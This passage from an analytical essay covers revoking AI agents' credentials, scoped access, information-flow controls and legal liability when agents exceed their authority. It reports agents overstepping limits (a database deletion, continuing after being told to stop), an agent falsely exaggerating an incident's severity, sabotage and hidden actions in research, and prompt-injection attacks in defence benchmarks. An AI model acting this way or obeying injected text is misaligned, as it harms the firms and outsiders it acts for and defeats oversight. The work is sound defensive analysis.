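acts in that time. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, recommend a similar calculation for the second part of the delay, multiplying the agent's rate by the credential's lifetime plus the time that news of the revocation takes to spread.

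The table applies the formula to an agent that makes ten calls a minute. It assumes the worst case for the two tokens, in which the issuer renewed them just before the firm noticed the problem and nothing cancels them early. It treats revocation under a live check as immediate.

| Method | Requests to the issuer per hour | Calls if the firm notices after 1 minute | After 15 minutes | After 8 hours |
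|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 1 | 610 | 750 | 5,400 |
| Five-minute token | 12 | 60 | 200 | 4,850 |
| Live check | 600 | 10 | 150 | 4,800 |

Compared with a one-hour token, a five-minute token prevents up to 550 calls and requires 11 extra requests an hour. A live check prevents only 50 more calls and requires another 588 requests an hour. For buying office supplies, the five-minute token looks like the better choice. But the choice hardly matters if the agent goes wrong overnight and nobody looks until morning, since even the live check then prevents only 11% of the calls possible with a one-hour token. A firm in that position would gain much more from an alert that wakes somebody up.

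Software can sometimes detect which agents should lose access. In one experiment in *Optional Traps* (2026), a system offered agents fake credentials and automatically revoked the access of any agent that used one. It caught three attacking agents 39, 54 and 59 seconds after offering them the credentials, then denied their 58 later requests while other agents kept their access. An agent making ten calls a minute could make about ten calls in 59 seconds. The method catches only agents that use the fake credentials, and it can also cut off legitimate ones. In another run, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key used the fake one instead and lost its access.

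The number of calls is also a poor measure of harm. The PocketOS deletion took a single call, so revoking the token after somebody noticed would have been too late. An agent may also speed up unless a rate limit keeps *r* from rising. The bank's 500-euro total caps the agent's spending however long the firm takes to notice.

The time *t*ᵣ ends only when the last service stops accepting the credential, which may be well after the issuer reports success. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) divide revocation into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, queues a message, gets an acknowledgement and confirms that the receiver has stored the message. Every gateway then enforces the revocation, and finally no forbidden action takes effect. They built a system with eight gateways and two receivers that passed on revocation messages, then cut the link between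 one receiver and its four gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored each message, but its gateways kept accepting the old authority. In every round of the test, 112 of 225 later calls took effect.

Those 112 calls show that an acknowledgement is not enough evidence that an agent has lost access. They cannot be used to estimate how often revocation fails, because the researchers had assigned them to the disconnected gateways. No message can reach a disconnected gateway, which is a good reason to combine revocation messages with short expiry. The gateway will then refuse the token within minutes anyway.

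### Helpers, queued orders and copied data

Revoking the purchasing agent's token may leave its helpers working. If the helpers hold macaroons derived from grant 7431, the bank can cancel that grant and refuse them all, because every derived macaroon contains the grant's identifier. Tokens from a central server may share no visible identifier, so the server must record which ones it derived from which. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an alternative called heartbeat-bound credentials. A helper's credential works only while its parent agent keeps sending signed proof that the parent is still active. When the proofs stop, the helper loses its authority within a set time, even if nobody knows that it exists. However, a crash or network fault in the parent also stops the helper.

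Work that an agent has already handed to other systems is harder to stop. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a task that has queued a message and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes its token and sees the program exit. All three steps succeed, but another program can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase.

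Zhu and Wang propose numbering each period of authority and having every service install a "fence", a point after which it refuses anything from the old period. The system declares the authority closed only when each service has accounted for work that arrived before its fence and for messages in transit between services. If any service cannot do this, the result is "indeterminate", however long the operator waits. In a small set of tests, late actions got through when the system only cancelled the task or only stopped issuing new authority, but failed once the fences were in place. If a supplier had no interface for fencing and reporting, the result would be indeterminate, and the firm would have to telephone to ask whether it could still cancel the order.

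Zhou and Zhang observe that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has gone. If the purchasing agent loses access to the firm's supplier contracts, it can't retrieve them again, but it may still have copies in its working files. The firm would need separate controls on those copies, and it can't recall a contract that the agent has already emailed to a stranger.

A different problem arises when nobody knows whether a request succeeded. Suppose the agent sends a 200-euro order, the connection fails, and the manager then revokes the token. The agent can't repeat the order, but the supplier may have already accepted it. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording the request and treating its share of the budget as possibly spent until the supplier confirms what happened. If the firm immediately gave a replacement agent the full 500 euros, it could pay for 700 euros of goods.

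### Agents with more than one source of authority

A helper may work for several agents at once. Suppose the purchasing agent and an invoicing agent have each authorised the same helper to read the firm's price lists, and the helper has passed this permission to a translation agent at another company. When the firm withdraws the purchasing agent's delegation, it must decide whether the helper and the translation agent should lose access.

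VERA's answer is that an agent loses its authority only if every path to it used the withdrawn link. Let *R*(*G*) be the set of agents that a chain of valid delegations connects to a principal in the graph *G*. If the firm withdraws the delegation *e*, the agents that should lose their authority are

*R*(*G*) \ *R*(*G* − *e*),

meaning those connected before the withdrawal and disconnected after it. In the example, this set is empty, because the invoicing agent's delegation still supports both the helper and the translation agent. A system that cancelled everything below the withdrawn link would wrongly stop them both. Had the purchasing agent been their only source of authority, both should lose it, but a system that could see only the firm's own agents would miss the translator.

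When the firm withdraws several delegations at once, its software has to remove all of them before it works out which agents are still connected. If the firm withdraws both delegations to the helper and the software checks each one separately, it will find each time that the other still supports the helper, and will cancel nothing. Liu and colleagues tested separate checks on nearly 40,000 combinations of withdrawals in random graphs, and in about 21% of cases some agents kept authority they should have lost.

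They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. On average, cancelling everything below a withdrawn link removed too much authority for 47% of links, while stopping at the boundary of one organisation removed too little for 62%. The researchers designed these workflows, so the figures do not show how often firms would have the problem. VERA applies only where one valid source of authority is enough. If the firm required both agents' approval, the helper should stop as soon as either withdrew it. VERA works out who should lose authority but relies on another system to send the notices.

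Zhu and Wang add that a helper that keeps its authority should not use the invoicing agent's permission to finish work that the purchasing agent started, because the withdrawal would then have no effect on that work. In their design, the helper must switch explicitly to the remaining source of authority, and the service must confirm that this source is sufficient by itself.

### Reducing authority when evidence weakens

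An agent's authority is usually revoked after someone decides that something has gone wrong. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes reducing it earlier, when the evidence that the agent is safe no longer applies. The principal sets the maximum authority, and the system works out how much of it the current evidence justifies. Test results count only if they are still valid and fit the agent's present circumstances.

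Shajari's example is a trading agent whose tests assumed normal market conditions. When a severe disruption breaks that assumption, the system might lower the agent's position limits, require human approval for each trade or let it only make recommendations, even though the agent itself has not changed. The system can restore the agent's authority when new evidence supports it, but never above the ceiling. Similarly, when the provider replaces the purchasing agent's underlying model, the firm could lower the agent's limit from 500 to 100 euros until the new version has passed the firm's tests.

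Each change in authority advances a counter, which lets the system catch queued actions that were approved before the change. For example, an order approved under number 41 may still be waiting when the agent's limit shrinks and the counter moves to 42. The service that carries out orders rejects this one because its number is out of date, and can require a fresh decision under the new limit. If the service checked only for approval, it would send the order despite the new limit.

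The proposal works only if someone records in advance which assumptions each piece of evidence relies on. If nobody wrote down that the purchasing agent's tests covered only orders in euros, a supplier's switch to dollars would not reduce the agent's authority. Shajari tested the design only on simulated trading, where it reduced and restored authority and rejected outdated orders as intended. Those tests suggest that the mechanism works, but they don't establish that the evidence would weaken before an agent caused harm.

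### Notice to the agent and to the supplier

Under section 3.10 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a principal can revoke an agent's actual authority at any time, even if the two agreed otherwise, with exceptions such as powers given as security. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Under section 3.09, authority can also end without a message from the principal, either at an agreed time or when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer consent.

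An agent's legal authority can therefore end before or after its technical access. Yue never authorised her agent to delete anything, and a human assistant who read "Stop don't do anything" would have had no authority to continue any part of the task. The agent still had access. Or the office manager might revoke the purchasing agent's token at the bank and forget to tell the agent. A human buyer in that position could still have actual authority to order on account. A refused payment might suggest that the firm had changed its mind, but it might equally look like a technical fault.

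Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. Under Section 3.11, it ends when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. Suppose the manager revokes the token at 10:00 on Wednesday and tells the agent to stop. At 10:05 the agent emails supplier A an order for 180 euros of toner, to be paid on invoice. The firm has paid for all 20 such orders that the supplier has filled, so the supplier ships the toner that afternoon. The bank no longer accepts the token and no money has left the account, but the firm probably still owes 180 euros.

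The result could change if the supplier had a practical way to check the agent's authority. A New York model jury instruction, reproduced by NYSBA (2020), requires anyone who deals with an agent to "make reasonable efforts to determine the actual scope of authority". If the supplier had agreed to check the token before each order and skipped the check at 10:05, its belief that the agent still had authority would be hard to defend. If it had checked at 9:58 and its software reused the answer under an agreement with the firm that allowed reuse for ten minutes, its belief was probably reasonable. A supplier that had never used tokens would have had no reason to suspect anything. The firm can end the uncertainty by writing to its suppliers when it revokes the token.

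A principal's death creates a similar gap, because under section 3.07 it ends the agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice of it, although the termination also takes effect against a third party who knows of the death. An AI agent that renews its user's subscriptions could keep doing so for months, because the one person who would have revoked its credentials is dead. Credentials that expire unless the user personally renews them would stop the agent even if no one else knew it existed.

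## Whether scoped credentials can limit the harm a misaligned agent does

Revocation helps only once somebody notices that an agent has gone wrong, and by then the agent may have been acting for most of the exposure window. A scoped credential should limit the damage from the start. If the purchasing agent can spend only 500 euros with three suppliers, why it spends badly should matter much less.

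### The containment argument

Stated in full, the case for relying on scope has five premises:

1. Every harmful act that the agent might attempt has to pass a check.
2. The agent holds only the credentials that its principal gave it.
3. The scope of those credentials leaves out harmful acts.
4. Acts within the scope do not combine into harm.
5. The agent cannot change the checks.

If all five are true, the scope limits the harm whatever the agent wants. Let *C* again be the set of histories of action that the credentials and checks let through, and let *h*(*c*) be the harm that a history *c* does. An agent that cannot avoid or alter the checks, and has no other credentials, can only produce a history in *C*. Therefore

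harm ≤ max *h*(*c*), taken over every *c* in *C*.

If the premises about scope and combination hold, the upper limit on the harm an agent can do is low. Few firms could get it down to zero, but a low limit may be good enough. For example, the purchasing agent's payments can't cost the firm more than 500 euros a week.

The inequality is attractive because it doesn't depend on the agent's aims, which nobody can yet read reliably and which might change when the provider replaces the underlying model. A limit enforced by the bank applies equally to an agent that misread its instructions, one that was deceived by a fraudster's web page and one that pursues aims of its own.

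Security officials already think about employees in a similar way. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) argues that US government bodies should treat AI models as possible insiders, people who can do harm with access they were properly given. The official definition covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so it doesn't depend on motive either. One of the paper's human examples is Terry Childs, a network engineer who had legitimate access to San Francisco's city network and denied others administrative control over parts of it.

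Employers tolerate broad access partly because the threat of punishment restrains their staff. Shajari adds that professional duty and career prospects restrain them. None of these restrains an AI agent with the same access as the employee it replaces, so the limits on its credential matter more.

### Whether the agent stays within the checks

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) cites incidents in which capable agents acted beyond the limits set for them. A firm therefore can't assume that every action passes a check, that the agent has only the credentials it was given, or that the agent can't interfere with the checks. For example, PocketOS's coding agent deleted the company's database with a token PocketOS had not meant it to use.

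The best reply is that a firm can test and improve these engineering conditions without knowing the agent's goals. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) enforces least privilege in the kernel, the core of an operating system, by running the agent in a compartment connected only to the functions its task needs. The evaluation also replaced the agent with a script that simulated an attacker in full control of it, so the result did not depend on a model behaving well. This tests containment better than watching a cooperative agent does, although the script covers only the attacks its author thought of.

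A check can also become inadequate when a tool changes. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts sending data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. The check still approves the call, even though nobody considered that disclosure. They suggest "effect contracts" that would describe what each tool may read, send and change. Someone would have to update the contract whenever the tool changed, and the firm might have to reconsider whether to let the agent use the tool.

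### Harm within scope

Suppose the firm's weekly supplies cost 420 euros from supplier B and 480 euros from supplier A, and the purchasing agent always orders from A. Every order passes the checks because it is for office supplies, goes to a named supplier and costs less than 500 euros. The firm loses 60 euros a week, or 3,120 euros a year. The payments look the same whether the agent misread a price list, was influenced by text that supplier A planted for AI agents, or has a preference of its own.

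Designers of access controls often exclude this kind of harm explicitly. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe a system that checks an agent's tool use, but they say it cannot stop an attacker from tricking the agent into favouring one valid product over another. They dropped two travel attacks from their tests because the hostile text only steered the agent from one legitimate hotel to another. *AC4A* (2026), which proposes another access control system, calls such control "necessary but insufficient" and acknowledges that it cannot make an agent take the correct action.

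Kanchi's experiments show the same limit without any attacker. In one simulation, two agents at a security desk must each resolve one incident before a deadline. They compete for a single escalation slot, which goes to the incident with the higher severity rating. Each agent can technically change the other's incident, but its assignment covers only its own. Nobody tells the agents to interfere with each other, though the scoring gives them a reason to.

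Kanchi tested two defences, a fixed rule that checks who owns an incident and a language model that judges each action before it happens. Both blocked every attempt to change the other agent's incident. They cut the other agent's needlessly missed deadlines from 14 or 15 in 40 runs to at most one. However, an agent could still take the slot by exaggerating the severity of its own incident. Its assignment allowed it to set that rating, and neither defence detected the false report.

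Defenders of containment can reply that they only claimed scoped credentials would limit harm. The firm's loss of 3,120 euros is far below the 26,000 euros a year that the credential allows, and many firms would accept that risk to avoid buying their own paper. This reply is good when the credential's limit is in the same units as the harm. It is much weaker for an agent that sends email, because one short message could disclose a planned takeover, and limiting the number of messages would hardly reduce that risk.

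The firm could instead narrow the scope to exclude bad choices, for example by having the payment service require the cheapest of three quotes. That would work well for identical boxes of paper. If delivery time and quality also matter, somebody has to write a rule for weighing them against price, which is the judgement the firm wanted to delegate. Narrow rules also block legitimate work. In a small banking test in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a strict list of approved actions cut task completion from 100% to 80% because it stopped a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

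Whoever writes the access rule also has to foresee the harm. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumed an honest policy author and left mistakes in the policy unaddressed. Even a careful author can miss something, as in *AC4A*'s example of an agent that is allowed to see this week's calendar but not next week's, and can still infer some of next week's meetings because they recur.

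### Harm by combination

A single agent can cause the kind of leak that two helpers can cause together. Suppose the firm lets its agent read a customer's file to find out which replacement part the customer needs, and send email to ask suppliers for quotes. The agent reads the file, which also contains the customer's home address and payment history, and pastes all of it into a message to a supplier. The file server correctly allows the reading and the mail server correctly allows the sending, but neither has information about what the other has approved. Hostile text could cause this leak by making the agent a confused deputy, but so could the agent's carelessness about what it includes.

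Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, addresses this with a gateway that remembers what an agent has done during a session. The gateway, which runs outside the model, assigns each tool to a type of action, such as "read confidential data" or "send outside the firm". The firm then lists pairs of types that must not occur in the same session. Let *X* be the set of forbidden pairs and *E* the set of types the agent has already used. The gateway refuses an action of type *t* if

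{*s*, *t*} ∈ *X* for some *s* in *E*.

In any one session, the agent can read the customer's file or send email outside the firm, but not both.

Muruaga proves that this works if every outcome the firm wants to prevent requires both actions in at least one pair on the list. Whichever action comes second, the first is already in the session history, so the gateway blocks the second and the outcome cannot occur. The proof also assumes that the list is complete and that the gateway processes actions one at a time. The firm can also prohibit longer sequences to cover leaks that take several steps but contain no forbidden pair.

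The gateway also limits session totals, such as irreversible acts, computing costs and estimated damage. If the firm allows two bank transfers, for example, the gateway refuses a third even if each transfer is acceptable by itself. A helper agent starts with its parent's totals already counted, so the parent can't reset them by handing work to a helper.

Muruaga tested the history rule on the InjecAgent benchmark. With the full list of forbidden pairs, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. The benchmark also contains 510 attacks that do harm directly, and 60.4% of these succeeded even with the full list. These attacks often need only one permitted act, so a record of earlier actions does little to stop them.

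The history also lasts for only one session, so the gateway would not connect a file that the agent read on Monday with an email it sent on Tuesday. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes 20 scenarios in which a misaligned act is impossible in one session but possible in a later one. In one, the agent first examines a settings file with read-only tools. Its next task needs permission to delete files, which also allows it to delete a documentation folder. A narrow scope in the first session does not limit what the agent can do in the second. Zhou and Zhang describe GAAP, a system that keeps a history of disclosures across tasks, which would help with leaks that span sessions.

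Forbidding pairs is also crude, because after the agent reads a customer's file, the gateway would refuse even an email that only ordered paper. Muruaga lets a task's declared purpose lift a ban before the session starts. But if the task requires both reading customer files and emailing suppliers, lifting the ban removes the pair rule's protection against leaks during that session.

### Information-flow rules

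*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes ordinary access control as a gate that either allows or denies access. An information-flow system also labels the data that passes through the gate and applies the same labels to anything the agent makes from that data.

A simple confidentiality label is the set of people who may read something. If an agent combines two documents whose permitted readers are *R*₁ and *R*₂, only people in both sets may read the result:

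*R* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂.

The system lets the agent send a result only to recipients who are allowed to read every source used to make it. *Flowsh* (2026) uses this rule for data leaving the system. Suppose only the office manager and the accounts department may read a customer's file, while anyone may read a supplier's catalogue. The agent can send the supplier an order based on the catalogue alone, but an email that draws on both documents can go only to the manager and accounts.

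Labels can also record whether data is trustworthy. *SPA* (2026) describes an integrity rule that low-trust data should not influence actions that require trusted input. Under this rule, the text of a web page could not determine whom the purchasing agent pays.

The main difficulty is that the system can't easily tell which of the things a language model has read influenced a particular output. Fides, one of the systems *SPA* describes, therefore combines the labels of everything the planning model has read and checks each tool call against the combined label. After the agent reads one customer's file, its order for paper carries the same restrictions as the file. *Sightline* (2026) calls this unnecessary spread of labels "label creep" and tries to keep only the labels of data that contributed to a call.

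*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to keep untrusted results in variables that the planning model can use without reading. The model could have the mail tool send "the contents of variable 3" to the manager, and any hostile text in the variable could not change the plan. This suits tasks where the agent only passes data along, but it is less useful if the agent has to read a supplier's reply to decide what to do next.

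Sometimes the firm needs to release restricted data, such as a customer's address to a courier. Somebody must then have the authority to relax the label. Zhou and Zhang warn that even a one-word answer can matter a great deal if the question is whether a confidential draft may leave the organisation. The system should therefore check that whoever answers "yes" has the right to approve the release.

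*Flowsh* also discusses a looser policy, which lets data go to people who could not normally read it as long as no hostile input influenced the decision. This is a reasonable way to stop outsiders from causing leaks, but it offers little protection against an agent with its own aims, which could decide to leak a file after reading only trusted material. The stricter rule would still block that leak because it always checks the recipients.

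### What enforcement achieves in tests

Progent, the system by Shi and colleagues, resembles Conseca in having a language model write a policy for each task and ordinary code enforce it. The model can also revise the policy as the agent learns more, and a solver compares the old and new versions. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, Progent accepts a new policy *P*′ automatically only if

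*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any other change needs approval. This lets Progent handle tasks whose details are in a document the agent hasn't read yet. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. One task on the list is to summarize recent messages and post the summary on Slack, a chat service, so Progent seeks approval to add the tools for this. When the agent looks up the user's Slack name, Progent narrows the posting permission to that one recipient. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The policy doesn't allow the agent to send email, so the attempt fails, and the agent then posts the summary.

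Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o. On *AgentDojo* (2024), where an attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's goal, Progent reduced the success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a similar benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These results assume a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded, and the reviewer had to decide on only 6% of the updates.

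Shi and colleagues report that Progent largely preserved the agent's ability to complete its tasks. Muruaga's later comparison suggests a larger drop in task completion. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and handwritten Progent policies, the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks under attack. Without a defence, it completed 68.8% and 96.2% in Muruaga's own version of the test. Bounded Agents did about as well as Progent. Across all four sets of tasks, it lowered completion by 8.6 percentage points if a simulated person could approve sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points if nobody could.

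*Authority Is Not a String* describes CapScope, a system that gives each helper in a coding task its own permissions. Before the task starts, a language model predicts which permissions it will need from the user's request and the names of the project's files. The software sets these as a fixed upper limit and gives each helper some of them. The helper that repairs the bug can edit the source code, but the helper that runs the tests can't. If that helper tries to replace a security key because of hostile text in the test results, CapScope refuses the edit.

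The test used five small Python repairs and five places to hide hostile text, with three trials of each combination, or 75 runs for each of four kinds of control.

| Control | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits beyond the user's own access | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of dangerous actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
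| One policy for the task, shared by all helpers | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list barely helped because the attacks relied on ordinary actions, such as writing to a project file. The shared policy did better, but it had to give every helper all the permissions the repair required. Under CapScope, the model still attempted the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs, so most of the protection came from the checks. Two of the seven failed repairs happened because the predicted ceiling left out a permission to edit code. The experiment used only one model, Qwen3.5-Flash, and the tasks were much smaller than a typical software project.

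Newer models make some of these benchmarks less informative. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), every model tested resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tasks without any enforcement. The two models in *aiAuthZ* also resisted every attack in its banking test, so the strict list only made the agents less useful there. But a model that resists one benchmark's attacks can still comply with others. Muruaga cites a contest with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 leading models complied at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

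To test the controls separately from the model, Muruaga inserted AgentDojo's attack after the agent's first legitimate action, simulating a model that already follows the attacker's instructions. Bounded Agents cut the success rate of leak attempts from 75–100%, depending on the kind of task, to zero. The rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attempts to manipulate things such as calendar entries and scheduled payments. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's own task, such as creating a calendar event. The other four succeeded because a pair was missing from the list.

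### Mistakes, hostile text and an agent's own aims

The evidence that scoped credentials limit harm is strongest for agents misled by hostile text. In the tests of Progent, CapScope and Bounded Agents, an outsider had a goal that usually required something the user's task did not. A narrow scope works well against such attacks because the attacker rarely gets to choose the agent's task. It works less well when the attacker wants something close to the task itself, as when supplier A tries to win the firm's orders.

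There is less direct evidence about agents that misread their tasks. Rashidi found that none of the access control papers in the survey addressed well-meant actions that the user hadn't requested, even though tests had shown that coding agents take them. The argument should still apply, since a bank refuses a payment to an unlisted supplier whether the agent made a mistake or followed a fraudster's instructions. But an agent that orders the wrong kind of paper from a listed supplier will pass every check.

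Kanchi's work offers some direct support, although its agents were competing and had not necessarily misunderstood anything. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's work in all 52 runs when its list of options included that action and described the benefit. It never did so when the list omitted the action, even though the tool was still available. Two newer Claude models declined in all 100 of their runs. A principal can therefore reduce overreach by choosing a better model or presenting the options differently, but a fixed rule about ownership doesn't depend on either.

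None of these tests involved an agent with stable goals of its own. Low attack success rates are weak evidence about such an agent, because they are averages over goals chosen by someone else. In Muruaga's test with inserted actions, only 18 of the 609 attacks succeeded (about 3%), but an agent that could choose its own goal might concentrate on the kinds of action the controls allow and succeed far more often. The benchmarks measure how often particular bad actions fall inside *C*, while the risk from such an agent depends on the worst history in *C*.

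Pistillo and colleagues note that models have sabotaged work and hidden their actions in research settings. This does not establish that they would do so in ordinary use. The paper recommends testing a model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls for behaviour that testing and monitoring miss. Monitoring is particularly useful for detecting harm that an agent does within the scope of its credentials. A manager who compares prices every month could discover that the purchasing agent always chooses supplier A, even though the bank had no reason to refuse any of the payments.

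For an agent with its own aims, the evidence shows at most that scoped credentials put an upper limit on the harm it can do, and only if the agent stays within the checks. How useful that limit is depends on the job. A purchasing agent that can spend up to 500 euros a week can cost the firm only that much, and perhaps cause some inconvenience, so a firm could reasonably use it without knowing its aims. A coding agent that can edit only one file in a bank's payment system has a narrower scope in one sense, but a bad change to that file could misdirect every customer's money. The bank would still need someone to review the code before it went live.

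## Who is liable under present law when an AI agent exceeds its authority

If the purchasing agent wastes the firm's own 500 euros, the firm loses money it chose to put at risk, and it can at most claim against the software provider. Outsiders never agreed to such a risk. Suppose the firm gave its agent a login left over from a joint stock-planning project with supplier A, and the login covers every customer's orders in supplier A's ordering system. While cancelling a duplicate order for the firm, the agent also treats forty other customers' orders as duplicates and deletes them. Supplier A spends 8,000 euros repairing the damage.

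Apparent authority doesn't help the supplier, because it applies only to whether a principal must honour a deal, and there was no deal. Unless a contract between the two companies covers the accident, the supplier needs a claim in tort, the law of wrongs that don't depend on a contract.

### An employer's liability for its employees

If a human buyer had carelessly deleted the orders, the supplier could probably recover from the firm without showing that the firm had done anything wrong. Under section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an employer is liable for torts an employee commits within the scope of employment. For this purpose, an employee is an agent whose principal has the right to control how the agent does the work.

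The scope of employment is wider than actual authority. A delivery driver whose employer has forbidden speeding is still delivering parcels when she speeds, so the employer has to pay if she hits someone. The buyer had no authority to touch other customers' orders, but was tidying up the firm's purchasing and so was probably within the scope of the job. An act falls outside the scope of employment when it is part of an independent course of conduct by which the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The 1834 English case *Joel v. Morison* called this a "frolic".

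The rule is hard to apply to software. Under the Restatement, a program is an instrument rather than an agent, so it can't be an employee. The rule also requires the employee to have committed a tort, and a program has no legal duty to breach. The law firm Baker McKenzie nevertheless thinks that agency principles support holding the company behind an AI agent responsible. A court could reach that result by asking whether a human employee who did the same thing would have been careless.

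The analogy to an employee works for an AI agent that misreads its task, because the agent is still trying to do the firm's work. It works badly for an agent that pursues its own aims, since that is something like a frolic, where an employee leaves the employer's work for purposes of his own. A court that applied section 7.07 would then release the firm when the software was most dangerous. That limit is tolerable with people because the victim can still sue the employee, but the victim can't sue an AI agent.

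### Negligence

The supplier can avoid these difficulties if the firm itself was careless. Section 7.05 of the Restatement makes a principal liable for harm caused by its negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Ordinary negligence law applies much the same standard to people who use dangerous tools. The supplier has to prove that the firm owed it a duty of care, that the firm failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss of a kind the law compensates.

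Credentials matter a great deal here, because giving an agent a login is a decision that people at the firm made. American courts sometimes judge such decisions with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which it is careless to leave out a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose it would have cost the firm 50 euros of an employee's time to set up an ordinary login, limited to the firm's own orders. If the broad login carried a 1% chance of an 8,000-euro accident, the expected loss was 80 euros and the firm should have made the change. If the chance was one in a thousand, the expected loss was only 8 euros and the firm's choice was reasonable.

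Nobody has a good estimate of *P* for ordinary office work. Benchmarks such as AuthorizationBench measure overreach on tasks designed to provoke it. A court would more likely look at what the firm knew, such as a warning in the product's manual or an earlier incident, and at what other firms do. In most states, the supplier would recover less because it issued a login that could delete anyone's orders and apparently asked for no confirmation.

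The kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle, because courts usually reject negligence claims for financial loss that doesn't stem from an injury or damaged property, though the exceptions vary by state. The supplier would want to argue that deleted records are damaged property, but courts have disagreed on this.

### Product liability

The supplier might instead claim against the company that built the agent. American product liability law covers manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. In many states, a claimant alleging a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. An agent that deletes forty records in another company's system without asking anyone could plausibly count as defective, since its builder could have added a confirmation step.

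Often one company supplies the model and another builds the agent around it. The maker of a component is generally liable if the component is defective, or if the maker substantially helped integrate it into a product that turned out to be defective. Baker McKenzie expects that the rules on component parts, defects and failures to warn will play a significant role in California lawsuits over AI agents.

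Courts developed these rules for physical goods, and whether software counts as a product is still unsettled in much of the United States. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot app go ahead, but only where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas in its output. Even where software counts as a product, product liability rarely covers purely financial loss. If the purchasing agent buys a 900-euro chair, the firm will have to rely on its contract with the provider, and that contract may well cap what the provider owes.

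The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 defines a product to include software, and its recitals mention AI systems by name. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for a defect without proof of carelessness, and a court assessing the defect must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. However, a court may presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

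But only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, including injury, damage to property not exclusively for professional use, and loss of data they don't use professionally. Someone whose AI agent deleted the family photographs could have a good claim, but Supplier A, a company that lost business records, would have none. Most of the harm a purchasing agent could do therefore falls outside the directive.

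### The defence that the AI acted by itself

California lawmakers passed Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) in 2025. As Baker McKenzie summarises the statute, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A defendant in any of the cases above might try this defence, which is close to the argument that the tribunal in *Moffatt* attributed to Air Canada and rejected.

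AB 316 preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. Under such a rule, the firm could not argue in its defence that its agent decided to delete the orders. It could still try to show that a fault in the supplier's system had already destroyed half of them, that nobody could have expected the agent to access other customers' orders, or that the supplier was partly to blame for issuing such a broad login.

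The argument that a firm couldn't have foreseen the harm is close to the forbidden argument that the agent was responsible, not the firm. But foreseeability concerns what the firm knew or had reason to expect, which has always mattered in negligence, while the forbidden argument tries to shift responsibility to the software. Defendants will have an incentive to present the forbidden argument as one about foreseeability. That should get harder as evidence of overreach accumulates, because a firm that has read about the PocketOS deletion can't easily call a similar one unforeseeable.

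The statute removes a defence but does not create a claim, so the supplier would still have to prove negligence or a defect. It also treats developers, modifiers and users alike, so it does not settle which of them should pay.

### The warranty of authority

An outsider who loses money on an unauthorised contract can normally recover it from the agent. Under section 6.10 of the Restatement, a person who purports to make a contract for someone else implicitly warrants having the power to do so. An agent who lacks that power must compensate the outsider, including for the benefit the outsider expected from the deal, even if the agent acted honestly. The agent avoids liability only if the principal ratifies the contract, the agent gave notice that there was no warranty, or the outsider knew that the agent had no actual authority.

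Suppose a firm's human buyer orders 5,000 euros' worth of chairs without authority, and the supplier has no grounds for claiming apparent authority against the firm. If the supplier can resell the chairs for only 4,300 euros, the buyer owes it the 700-euro difference, so the supplier is no worse off than if the sale had been valid. The law can thus release the firm without making an innocent supplier bear the loss.

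If the AI purchasing agent places the same order, nobody gives the warranty. Software owns nothing, and the supplier can't sue it. If a court decides that the firm need not honour the order because the agent lacked authority, the supplier loses 700 euros and has nobody else to sue. A human buyer could probably cover a loss of that size, though few office buyers could pay 700,000 euros.

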